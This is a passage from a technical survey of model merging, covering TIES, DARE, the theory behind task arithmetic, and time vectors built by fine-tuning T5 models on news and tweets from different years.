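Song and Zheng use this bound to explain why a shared base helps. Halving the distance between two models cuts the worst possible penalty for averaging them by three quarters. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a large distance does not prove that averaging will fail.

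Averaging independently trained networks has a further problem, because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Consider a tiny network with two internal units that computes $y = v_1w_1x + v_2w_2x$. One version has $w$ = (2, 0) and $v$ = (1, 0), so it uses only the first unit and gives $y = 2x$. Another has $w$ = (0, 2) and $v$ = (0, 1), so it uses only the second and also gives $y = 2x$. Their average has $w$ = (1, 1) and $v$ = (0.5, 0.5), which gives $y = x$. A layer with $n$ units can be arranged in $n!$ orders, and nothing makes two separate training runs settle on the same one. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network largely keep its order.

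This is why weight arithmetic generally starts from a shared base. But a shared base doesn't guarantee a low-error path. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between some CLIP models fine-tuned with high learning rates, and interpolation can also fail after very long training.

### Interference and TIES

Even without a barrier, combined task vectors can interfere with each other. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes two causes. The first is dilution. If one task needs a large change to a weight and the others barely change it, averaging shrinks the change that task needs. The second is sign conflict, as with the third weight of the toy model, which task A lowers and task B raises.

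Fine-tuning changes many weights that hardly affect the result. Yadav and colleagues found that keeping only the largest 20% of the changes in a task vector preserved nearly all of its performance, on average over eleven tasks. They also found sign conflicts among these large changes, even with just two models, and the conflicts became more frequent as they added more models.

TIES (short for "trim, elect sign and merge") deals with both problems before adding anything to the base model. Suppose there are three task vectors with four weights each:

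| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Task B | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Task C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Plain average | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

1. **Trim.** Keep the largest changes in each vector, ignoring their signs, and set the others to zero. The usual share is 20%, but this example keeps two of the four. Task A keeps 0.8 and 0.6, task B keeps −0.5 and 0.4, and task C keeps 0.4 and 0.6.
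2. **Elect signs.** For each weight, add up the remaining positive changes and the remaining negative ones, and choose the sign with the larger total. Weight 1 has 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 on the positive side and 0.5 on the negative side, so the positive sign wins.
3. **Merge.** Average only the changes that have the winning sign, leaving out the zeros. Weight 1 becomes (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. Weight 2 keeps the full 0.6 from task A, because the other two tasks no longer dilute it.

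The last step is to multiply the merged vector by $\lambda$ and add it to the base model. TIES resolves the conflict over weight 1 by discarding task B's decrease. It therefore helps most when the discarded changes are unimportant, but the size of a change is only a rough guide to its importance.

In the original tests, TIES usually did better than the alternatives. The table gives average scores with coefficients tuned on held-out data, except for plain averaging, which has nothing to tune. The joint row gives the scores of a single model trained on all the tasks.

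| Method | T5, base size | T5, large | CLIP, small | CLIP, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Joint training | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |

TIES beat task arithmetic by 0.7 to 3.6 points but still fell well short of joint training. In a comparison without held-out data, where Yadav and colleagues used fixed settings for both methods, TIES did worse than task arithmetic on the smaller T5 model (69.7 against 73.2) and better on the other three models.

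### DARE

In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) use DARE ("drop and rescale"), which sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability $p$ and divides the surviving changes by $1-p$. With $p = 0.9$, about one change in ten survives and becomes ten times as large.

This works because a layer mostly adds up many small contributions. If one change contributes $\Delta w\,x$ to a sum, its expected contribution after DARE is

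$$p\cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot\frac{\Delta w\,x}{1-p} = \Delta w\,x,$$

which is the same as before. An expected value is only an average, however. If a sum has ten equal contributions and $p$ is 0.9, all ten disappear about 35% of the time. With thousands of contributions, such accidents mostly even out. This fits the finding that larger models can lose a larger share of their changes. Yu and colleagues could remove 90% of the changes with little effect in many models, and 99% in a model with 70 billion parameters. Rescaling is essential, since dropping just 30% or 40% without it made results noticeably worse.

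Dropping changes also makes it less likely that two tasks change the same weight. At $p$ = 0.9, the chance that two vectors both keep their change to a given weight is 1%. DARE has no rule for choosing between opposite signs when both changes remain, but people can use it before TIES or plain task arithmetic. In one test, Yu and colleagues combined an instruction-following model with a maths model, and the result scored 3.18% higher than the maths model on school maths problems.

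DARE worked with ordinary fine-tuning on examples of a task, which mostly changed each weight by no more than 0.002. It stopped working when continued pretraining on raw text changed weights by about 0.03. Researchers usually have raw text for a new period, so a method that works for task vectors may not work for vectors that represent years or months.

### Merging current language models

Most of these tests used small models and clearly separate tasks. In practice, people often want to combine whatever fine-tuned models they can find online, including ones with overlapping or conflicting aims. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested such merges in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, using Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, they downloaded 12 fine-tuned versions ("experts") on subjects ranging from maths and medicine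 to Italian and smart-home control. They merged random groups of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 experts, then all 12, and ran every merged model on 16 standard benchmarks.

The experts themselves were mostly disappointing. Only a quarter scored higher than the model they came from, and the average expert scored 1.11 points lower. This table gives the average change from the original model, in percentage points:

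| Method | 2 experts | 12 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

Model Stock interpolates between the original model and the average of the experts, and stays closer to the original when the experts' vectors point in different directions. TSV-Merge and Iso-C are newer methods that rework the main directions of change in each table of weights. The oldest and simplest method did best, although merging twelve experts gained it only one point. With Llama 3.1 8B, merging never beat the best single expert. Hitit and colleagues report that merging did beat the best expert for the other three models. For the two Qwen models, however, the expert they list as the best scores below the original model, so a merged model could beat that expert without improving on the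 original.

This study calls its method task arithmetic, but it is a uniform soup. The software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of experts, which gives $\theta_{\text{pre}} + \frac{1}{12}\sum_i\tau_i$ for all twelve. This probably explains much of the result. The experts' vectors were nearly perpendicular, and the average of twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length is about 0.29 times as long as each one. The merged model therefore stays close to the original, where merging can do little harm. When Hitit and colleagues added the vectors without dividing, accuracy fell quickly as $\lambda$ rose.

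TIES removes much of this protection, because it discards the small changes and opposing signs that would otherwise shrink the average. Its accuracy fell steadily as $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 1.9, so the main comparison used 0.1. At that setting TIES hardly changes the model, so it can neither help nor hurt much. The study therefore shows that resolving sign conflicts adds little when the experts don't have clearly separate specialities, not that it is a bad idea in general. In a separate test with three medical and three maths experts, merging all six did about as well in each subject as merging only the three experts for that subject, and plain averaging achieved this as well as TIES did.

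Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2026), in *Souper-Model*, found a much larger difference in favour of averaging. They look for parts of a test on which different models do well, pick the best model for each part, and then try different weights for the average. The main test was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures whether a model can call software tools correctly. Starting with five public models of 8 billion parameters, they chose three and gave them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The scores are in per cent:

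| Model | Tool use | MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | LongBench (long texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2 (weight 0.7) | 72.4 | 33.1 | 24.4 |
| ToolACE-2 (0.2) | 68.7 | 34.1 | 30.9 |
| watt-tool (0.1) | 67.8 | 34.2 | 22.7 |
| Weighted soup | 76.5 | 38.9 | 24.7 |
| TIES | 43.8 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| DARE | 44.4 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

Choosing the models mattered as much as weighting them. A uniform soup of all five scored 69.8 on tool use, below the best single model, while a uniform soup of the chosen three scored 74.0. The 76.5 is probably a little too high, because Maiti and colleagues chose both the models and the weights using the leaderboard scores they report. The soup showed no significant losses on other tests, so it is less likely to suit only this leaderboard.

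That bias can't explain why TIES and DARE trail by more than 30 points. Both scored zero on the multi-turn part of the tool test. Their MMLU-Pro scores are below the 10% that guessing would give with ten options per question, so the merged models may have failed to answer in the required form. Hitit and colleagues' results suggest that a smaller $\lambda$ might have prevented some of this. Still, anyone merging current language models should try a plain average first and test any more elaborate method on tasks that need exact output.

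### Moving gradually between kinds of text

Merging studies usually look for one good combination of models, but Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, studied how the output changes across the whole range of combinations. They used LoRA to fine-tune a base model on several kinds of text, then mixed the resulting models using non-negative coefficients that summed to one. As they varied the coefficients, the attributes of the generated text changed predictably and consistently. Most attributes could be adjusted with little effect on the others, but for some pairs, changing one also shifted the other.

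This is a stronger property than linear mode connectivity, which requires only that the models along the line keep working. Here a model's position on the line also predicts what kind of text it will write. Similarly, using interpolation to fill the gap between 2012 and 2016 works only if a model with weights partway between those of the two years' models also suits text from the years between.

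## Why adding weights can work, and when it should not

Neural networks are very non-linear, so there is no obvious reason why the sum of two useful weight changes should also be useful. Fine-tuned models that share a base model stay close enough together for their combinations to work at all, but that doesn't explain why adding two task vectors should give a model both skills. Each of the three main explanations rests on assumptions that real models only partly meet.

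### Linearisation

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning barely moves the weights. Over a short distance the outputs might change in proportion to the weights, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. If $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of a network with weights $\theta$ for an input $x$, then near the base model

$$f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\tau)\approx f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}})+\tau\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}).$$

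The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. Linearisation replaces the network with the right-hand side. In a linearised network, the effects of two task vectors on the output add up.

The WiSE-FT paper suggested that fine-tuned CLIP models behave roughly like this. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the idea on the eight image tasks from the first task arithmetic experiments. They put ordinary task vectors into the linearised network, which should make little difference if the explanation is right. They also fine-tuned the linearised network, which gives different vectors. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for the smallest and largest of their three CLIP models. Lower is better for negation, which had to preserve 95% of ImageNet accuracy.

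| Model | Eight tasks added, small | Eight tasks added, large | One task negated, small | One task negated, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | 64.4 | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary network and vectors | 71.4 | 85.1 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Linearised network, ordinary vectors | 57.1 | 75.2 | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| Linearised network, its own vectors | 76.5 | 88.5 | 10.9 | 7.9 |

With ordinary task vectors, linearising the network lowered accuracy after addition by 14 points in the small model and 10 in the large one, so task arithmetic doesn't work through linearity alone. But the linearised network did better at negation, and after addition it kept a larger share of its own single-task accuracy (81.9% against 76.5% in the small model). Fine-tuning the linearised network directly gave the best results. Linearity seems to reduce interference, even though task arithmetic can work without it.

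Linearity alone does not stop one task's vector from affecting another task, as Iurada and colleagues point out. Suppose a model computes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which is linear in its weights. If task A's inputs are all (1, 0) and task B's are all (0, 1), training on B changes only $w_2$ and never affects A. If B's inputs are (1, 1) instead, training on B changes both weights equally, say by −0.3 each. The effects of the two tasks' vectors still add up, but adding B's vector now has the unwanted effect of lowering the output on A's inputs by 0.3.

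### Weight disentanglement

The first version of this toy model has the property that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the output only on its own task's inputs. Let $D_t$ be the set of inputs for task $t$, with no input belonging to two tasks. Then for any coefficients $\alpha_t$ in the range of interest,

$$f\Big(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\sum_s\alpha_s\tau_s\Big)=\begin{cases}f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } D_t,\\ f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}) & \text{if } x \text{ is in none of the sets.}\end{cases}$$

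For example, a model with added vectors for traffic signs and satellite photographs should classify traffic signs as if only the traffic-sign vector had been added. It should give the base model's answers on pictures of neither kind. The network doesn't have to be linear to satisfy the formula, and it can do so even if it performs badly on both tasks.

Real models satisfy it only approximately, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure a disentanglement error. For two tasks, it is

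$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\sum_{t=1}^{2}\Pr_{x\sim D_t}\big[\hat y(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_t\tau_t)\neq\hat y(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\big],$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. In words, it is the share of each task's inputs on which adding the other vector changes the prediction, summed over the two tasks. In the small CLIP model the error was low near the base model and rose when both coefficients exceeded 1, which fits the earlier finding that coefficients below 1 usually work best.

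### What pretraining contributes

Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with networks that started from random weights, the smallest averaged 48.5% on the task it had trained on. Adding all eight vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the 5.3% before any training. Linearised networks also failed, with 27.8% on single tasks and 3.8% after addition. Weights travel far when training starts from scratch, which can increase the effect of a network's curvature, but linearised networks have no such curvature. Their failure must therefore come from each vector also changing the answers on other tasks' inputs. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a high disentanglement error for a randomly initialised network on every pair of tasks it shows.

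A second test examined how training on one picture affects the output on another. In a linearised network, the size of this effect depends on the dot product of the two pictures' gradients, $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$, called the neural tangent kernel. If the kernel is zero for every pair of pictures with one from each task, training on one task can't affect the other. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues split a CLIP model's kernel into its basic patterns. The patterns that represented a satellite photograph task were much stronger on satellite photographs than on pictures of cars, so the two tasks were at least partly separate.

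In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that disentanglement describes the desired result without explaining how pretraining produces it. They propose that a good base model uses different internal features for different tasks, and they prove that complete separation of features would be sufficient for disentanglement. The proof assumes the linear approximation, which CLIP doesn't follow closely. Its guarantee also no longer holds if two tasks share a feature, and Liu and colleagues accept that complete separation is rare. To support their proposal, they report that the columns of CLIP's weight tables are nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence because random vectors in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

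Merging also seems to preserve an update best when the base model could already partly do what the update teaches. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) made 639 small LoRA updates to Llama 3.2 3B, each correcting one wrong answer to a factual question, and merged each update with random selections of the others. A correction was more likely to survive if the base model had already given the right answer almost as much probability as the wrong answer it ranked first. In a separate test with 81 text tasks and Mistral 7B, merging did less damage to the tasks that the base model was already good at. If the same holds for time edits, they should be least reliable for periods that are missing from the base model's training data.

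### Task vectors as gradients

Another explanation starts from how training works. Suppose $L$ is the loss on a dataset (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and $\eta$ is the learning rate. One step of gradient descent from the base model gives

$$\theta_1=\theta_{\text{pre}}-\eta\nabla L(\theta_{\text{pre}}).$$

In full-batch gradient descent, every step uses the whole dataset, so one step is also one epoch, or one pass through the data. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, point out that subtracting the base model then leaves

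$$\tau=\theta_1-\theta_{\text{pre}}=-\eta\nabla L(\theta_{\text{pre}}).$$

After one such epoch, the task vector is exactly minus the learning rate times the gradient. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so adding the vectors of several tasks gives

$$\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda\sum_t\tau_t=\theta_{\text{pre}}-\lambda\eta\,\nabla\sum_tL_t(\theta_{\text{pre}}).$$

The right-hand side is one step of joint training on all the tasks, with a learning rate of $\lambda\eta$, so task arithmetic here gives the same model as joint training, even if the tasks share inputs. The model may still be poor, because a joint step can help one task at the expense of another.

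The match is no longer exact after the first epoch. Consider a model with a single weight $w$ that starts at 0. Task A has the loss $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$, task B has the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, and the learning rate is 0.1. Training moves the weight to these values:

| Training | Task A alone | Task B alone | Sum of the two vectors | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
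| 2 steps | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Until it stops changing | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The second joint step starts from 0.30, where both losses are already less steep. The separate runs start their second steps from 0.20 and 0.10, so each takes a slightly larger step than it would if the other task's progress were included. Over many steps, the sum of their updates goes much too far. A coefficient of 0.5 would bring the sum back to 1.5, which may partly explain why small coefficients work well for long-trained models.

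The gap after two steps is 0.03, or three times the square of the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in general, the gap scales roughly with the square of the learning rate when that rate is small, so halving it for a fixed number of steps cuts the gap to about a quarter. The gap also depends on how sharply the losses curve. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper limit on the main part of the gap for simple feed-forward networks, but not for transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

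In tests with seven image datasets, merging models after one epoch of fine-tuning worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. The gradients from the first five epochs also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. This supports the idea that the start of training largely sets the direction of a task vector. But ordinary fine-tuning updates the weights after every small batch, so one epoch often takes hundreds of steps and the exact result doesn't apply.

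*Task Vector Descent* (2026) shows that scaling a task vector by a small $\lambda$ isn't the same as training with a lower learning rate. Two steps on task A move the weight to 0.38, and halving that vector gives 0.19, whereas two steps at half the learning rate give 0.195. The results differ because scaling shrinks the main effect and the second-order correction by the same factor, while a lower learning rate shrinks the correction more than the main effect.

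### Aligned, irrelevant and contradictory tasks

Much depends on how two tasks are related, which the gradient account does not consider. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove results about this without linearising the network. They study a very small transformer with one layer and one attention head (attention controls how much each token draws on the others). Every task is a yes-or-no question about a set of tokens. Some tokens match the task's pattern $\mu$, some match its opposite $-\mu$, and the rest are irrelevant. The answer is "yes" if $\mu$ is more common than $-\mu$.

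The relation between tasks A and B is the dot product of their patterns, $\rho=\mu_A\cdot\mu_B$, which is positive for aligned tasks, zero for irrelevant ones and negative for contradictory ones. For the edited model $\theta_{\text{pre}}+\tau_A+\lambda\tau_B$, the results are as follows:

- **Addition** gives a model that can do both tasks if they are irrelevant or aligned and $\lambda\ge1-\rho+\beta$, where $\beta$ is a small constant. If $\rho$ is 0.7, a $\lambda$ slightly above 0.3 is enough, because learning A has already taught the model much of B. For contradictory tasks, no value of $\lambda$ works well for both.
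- **Negation** makes the model fail at B while keeping A if the tasks are irrelevant or contradictory. It becomes harder the more the tasks are aligned, and for strongly aligned tasks there is no suitable $\lambda$.

In both cases $\lambda$ must not be too large in either direction, because the possible error on task A grows with its size.

Li and colleagues also tested a real image model on telling odd digits from even ones. In the dataset for task A, most odd digits were red and most even ones were green. In the dataset for task B, colour was linked to the answer in the same way (aligned), in the opposite way (contradictory) or not at all (irrelevant). The table gives the best $\lambda$ for each aim and the resulting accuracy in per cent.

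| Relation | $\lambda$ to keep both | A | B | $\lambda$ to forget B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 1.4 | 91.8 | 88.4 | −0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Aligned | 0.2 | 95.6 | 92.5 | 0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Contradictory | 0.6 | 79.5 | 62.5 | −1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

The pattern matches the theory. Like the negated digits vector's score earlier, the 5.0% in the last row is far below chance, so it doesn't show that the model forgot the task.

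A third result covers analogies and other combinations of vectors for a task with no vector of its own. Suppose the known tasks are irrelevant to each other, and $\gamma_i$ is the dot product of the new task's pattern with that of known task $i$. The combination $\theta_{\text{pre}}+\sum_i\lambda_i\tau_i$ works on the new task if at least one $\gamma_i$ isn't zero and

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\gamma_i\ge1+c,\qquad\sum_i\lambda_i\gamma_i^2\ge1+c,\qquad|\lambda_i|\,\beta\le c$$

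for some $c$ between 0 and 1. The first two conditions require enough of the relevant vectors, and the third stops any coefficient from getting so large that it adds errors of its own. In another test with coloured digits, the best combination of two vectors scored 91.7% on a new task. The better of the two original models scored 88.1%, and a model trained on the new task scored 92.2%.

The conditions are hard to use in practice because they require the values of $\gamma_i$. Li and colleagues estimated these by comparing each model's outputs with those of a model fine-tuned on the new task, which someone who needs an analogy doesn't have. The proofs also start from random weights rather than pretrained ones, so they don't account for the effects of pretraining. They still hold if each task vector is reduced to rank 1, which gives some support to making task vectors with LoRA.

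### Fine-tuning that keeps tasks apart

Iurada and colleagues use the idea of disentanglement to make better task vectors. In a linearised network, adding task A's vector doesn't change the outputs on task B if $\tau_A\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}})=0$ for every input $x$ of task B. Checking this directly would require task B's data, which someone fine-tuning on A may not have. Their method, TaLoS, instead updates only the weights with the smallest gradients, since changing these has little effect on any output. They found that these weights are largely the same for every task. When they removed the 10% of weights that mattered least for one task, the base model kept its accuracy on the others too.

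TaLoS usually updates between 1% and 10% of the weights. The gradients of these weights stay nearly constant during training, so the network behaves almost linearly without the overhead of linearising it. The table compares three kinds of fine-tuning on the smallest CLIP model and the largest T5 model tested. The "added" and "negated" columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuning | CLIP, added | CLIP, negated | CLIP, seconds per step | T5, added | T5, negated | T5, seconds per step |
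|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3 | 24.0 | 0.37 | 75.4 | 41.5 | 0.99 |
| Linearised | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.70 | 69.4 | 41.4 | 1.89 |
| TaLoS | 79.7 | 11.0 | 0.16 | 79.1 | 37.2 | 0.49 |

TaLoS was the fastest and most accurate method in both models, and on T5 it needed 12 GiB of memory instead of 30. But it beat linearised fine-tuning by only 0.1 points when adding tasks in the largest CLIP model, and only equalled ordinary fine-tuning in the smallest T5. Linearised fine-tuning helped CLIP but lowered T5's score by 6 points, so results from image models don't necessarily carry over to text.

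Liu and colleagues fine-tune with a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update to be perpendicular to one another. In the largest CLIP model, this raised accuracy after adding eight tasks from 84.1% to 88.2%, and the combined model was as accurate as the eight separate ones. The separate models must therefore have averaged about 88%, compared with about 94% without the penalty, so part of the apparent drop in interference comes from each model learning less about its own task.

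### Overlapping periods

Interference tends to increase as tasks become more closely related. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, added pairs of task vectors to language models and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those expected if the two effects simply added up. They divided the mismatch by the total change from the base model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming prompts, the result was 0.4% for a code vector paired with a random one, 2.5% for code and maths, and 8.5% for code and safety. It was highest, at 9.3%, for two vectors trained on the same task, although some of that comes from moving twice as far in much the same direction.

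The prompt format also had a large effect. On ordinary programming prompts, code and safety interfered 6.9 percentage points more than code and maths. The gap fell to 0.3 points when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the template used for fine-tuning. A test that uses only the training format can therefore miss interference.

News from two different years is much closer to a single task than code and maths are. The definition of disentanglement assumes that no input belongs to two tasks, which is a poor fit here. Traffic signs and satellite photographs are easy to tell apart, but news from 2012 and 2016 overlaps heavily. An article from either year could contain the words "US Secretary of State", which a model fine-tuned on 2012 should continue with "Hillary Clinton" and one fine-tuned on 2016 with "John Kerry". The formula would require a model with both vectors to match both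 answers, which is impossible. This is an inference from the definition, not an experimental finding, and it doesn't mean that combining time vectors must fail. But disentanglement gives no reason to expect that two years' vectors won't interfere with each other. Nylund and colleagues also find that vectors for adjacent periods lie closer together in weight space.

The gradient account is more encouraging because it allows inputs to overlap. For vectors made with a single full-batch step,

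$$\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha\tau_{2012}+(1-\alpha)\tau_{2016}=\theta_{\text{pre}}-\eta\nabla\big[\alpha L_{2012}+(1-\alpha)L_{2016}\big].$$

Interpolating between the two years is then the same as taking one training step on a mixture of their news. This should help with 2014 to the extent that the news from that year resembles such a mixture. It could work for a word that gradually became more common between 2012 and 2016, but not for a name that was in the news only in 2014.

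## Time vectors: construction, geometry and filling gaps between two periods

A time vector is a task vector for a period instead of a task. Nylund and colleagues fine-tune a base model on text from a single year or month $t$ and subtract the base model's weights:

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

Time vectors are useful only if the vectors for different periods are related, so that, for example, the vectors for 2012 and 2016 help with text from 2014.

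### Models and data

Nylund and colleagues used T5-small (about 60 million parameters), T5-large (770 million) and T5-3B (3 billion). They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each period of the following datasets.

| Data | Periods | Training data per period | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 2012–2016, yearly | about 67,000 articles (47 million tokens) | Perplexity |
| News articles (T5-small only) | 2012–2016, monthly | 7.1 million tokens | Perplexity |
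| Tweets | 2015–2020, yearly | about 2 million tweets | Perplexity |
| News summaries | 2012–2016, yearly | equal-sized sets | ROUGE-L |
| Tweets labelled by party | 2015–2020, yearly | equal-sized sets | Macro F1 |

The appendix adds scientific abstracts and two more classification tasks: predicting an article's publisher and predicting which conference accepted a paper. Nylund and colleagues released more than 500 fine-tuned models and estimate that the whole project took about 2,400 GPU-hours.

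Fine-tuning could change every weight in T5-small. In the two larger models, LoRA changed only two of the weight matrices in each attention layer, so the time vector is zero everywhere else. Differences between T5-small and T5-3B may therefore reflect the fine-tuning method as well as model size. Nylund and colleagues trained each model only once, with the same random seed, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between training runs.

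### Decay by year and by month

They first tested every yearly model on every year. Some years are harder to predict than others for any model, so they expressed each score as a percentage difference from the average of all the models on that test year. On this scale, performance fell roughly linearly as the gap between training and test years grew. For T5-3B, each extra year worsened performance by about 0.5% on news perplexity, 2.9% on tweet perplexity, 6.4% on summarisation and 7.7% on party classification. A linear fit explained about 90% of the variation in each case. With raw scores, it explained only 34% of the variation in news perplexity, because the differences between test years obscured the effect.

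The loss on news is small, so any edit can recover little. T5-small lost 1.7% per year on the same news, about three times as much as T5-3B. Larger models may degrade more slowly over time, or LoRA may have fitted them less closely to the year they were finetuned on.

For the monthly test, Nylund and colleagues trained T5-small on each of 58 months of news (two months were missing from the archive) and tested each model on all 58. Each model did best on its own month. Models also did slightly better than expected on the same calendar month in other years, so a grid of the results shows faint stripes every 12 months. Nylund and colleagues suggest that coverage of holidays and the weather may explain the pattern, and that other kinds of text, such as novels, may not show it.

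The seasonal effect is small. Nylund and colleagues compared average perplexity when the month and year both matched, when only the month matched, and for all other pairs. Matching only the month gave about a seventh of the advantage of matching both. Still, the effect means that time in these models is partly cyclical. In one respect, December 2013 is closer to December 2012 than to June 2013, and a straight path between two months can't reproduce a yearly cycle.

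### Similar periods have similar vectors

The weights show a similar pattern. Vectors for neighbouring years have higher cosine similarities than vectors for distant years, and the monthly vectors show the same 12-month stripes. Nylund and colleagues measured how well this similarity predicts performance. The table gives Pearson correlations, which are 1 or −1 when two quantities follow a straight line exactly and 0 when they have no linear relation. The last three rows replace vector similarity with vocabulary overlap, the share of the 10,000 most frequent words that the training and test texts have in common.

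| Predictor | News perplexity | Summarisation | Party classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector similarity, T5-small | −0.87 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Vector similarity, T5-large | −0.74 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Vector similarity, T5-3B | −0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Vocabulary overlap, T5-small | −0.96 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Vocabulary overlap, T5-large | −0.95 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Vocabulary overlap, T5-3B | −0.94 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

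More similar vectors go with better performance on all three tasks. The correlations for news are negative only because lower perplexity is better, while higher ROUGE-L and F1 are better. Similarity explains about 39% of the variation in performance where the correlation is weakest (0.63) and about 75% where it is strongest (−0.87).

Vocabulary overlap was the better predictor in every comparison, so counting words gives a better estimate of how badly a model will do on another year's text than fine-tuning two models and comparing their weights. Nylund and colleagues take this as a sign that changes in meaning matter more than explicit dates, which make up very few of the 10,000 words. But the overlap only measures which words are common, so new names and topics could produce the same result even if no word changed its meaning.

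The monthly correlations were −0.67 for vector similarity and −0.89 for vocabulary overlap. The first figure includes the 58 comparisons of a vector with itself. These have a similarity of exactly 1 and the best performance, so they probably make the correlation look stronger.

Nylund and colleagues also trained T5-small on the months in order, without going back to the base model, and compared its vector with the yearly vectors along the way. For both party classification and news language modeling, after adjusting for each year's average similarity, the model's vector was most similar to a given year's vector just after training on that year's months. Party classification performance on a year also peaked at that point and then declined, but news perplexity kept improving on every year as the model trained on more news.

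Nylund and colleagues describe the time vectors as lying on a manifold, which here means a smooth curve or surface in weight space. That doesn't guarantee that a middle year's vector lies on the straight line between its neighbours. Suppose the toy model has these yearly vectors:

$$\tau_{2012}=(0.1,\,0.4,\,0),\quad \tau_{2014}=(0.3,\,0.4,\,0.2),\quad \tau_{2016}=(0.5,\,0.4,\,0).$$

The cosine similarity is 0.86 between 2012 and 2014, 0.90 between 2014 and 2016, and 0.80 between 2012 and 2016, so neighbouring years are the most similar. The midpoint of the 2012 and 2016 vectors is (0.3, 0.4, 0). It matches the 2014 vector in the first weight, which rises steadily, and the second, which is the same in all three years, but not in the third, which differs only in 2014.

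### Swapping parts of two models

Nylund and colleagues tested which weights matter most for adapting a model to a later year. They took a T5-small model fine-tuned on the first year of a dataset, replaced some of its parts with those of a model fine-tuned on the last year, and tested it on the last year's data. The parts were the embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers), the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Lower is better in the two perplexity columns.

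| Parts from the last year's model | News perplexity | Tweet perplexity | Summarisation | Party classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.72 | 6.69 | 35.11 | 59.0 |
| Feed-forward layers | 35.31 | 13.25 | 35.17 | 61.7 |
| Attention layers | 36.23 | 14.95 | 34.49 | 61.0 |
| Embeddings | 36.13 | 16.65 | 34.30 | 59.0 |
| Everything except embeddings | 34.57 | 13.46 | 37.24 | 79.9 |
| Everything | 33.51 | 5.79 | 38.89 | 80.0 |

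For party classification, swapping the embeddings made no difference, and swapping everything else worked as well as using the final year's model. Nylund and colleagues conclude that temporal misalignment is "somewhat isolated" to the attention and feed-forward layers. But swapping only the feed-forward layers gained 2.7 points and swapping only the attention layers gained 1.9, compared with 20.9 for swapping everything except the embeddings. Most of the gain therefore depends on having several parts from the same year.

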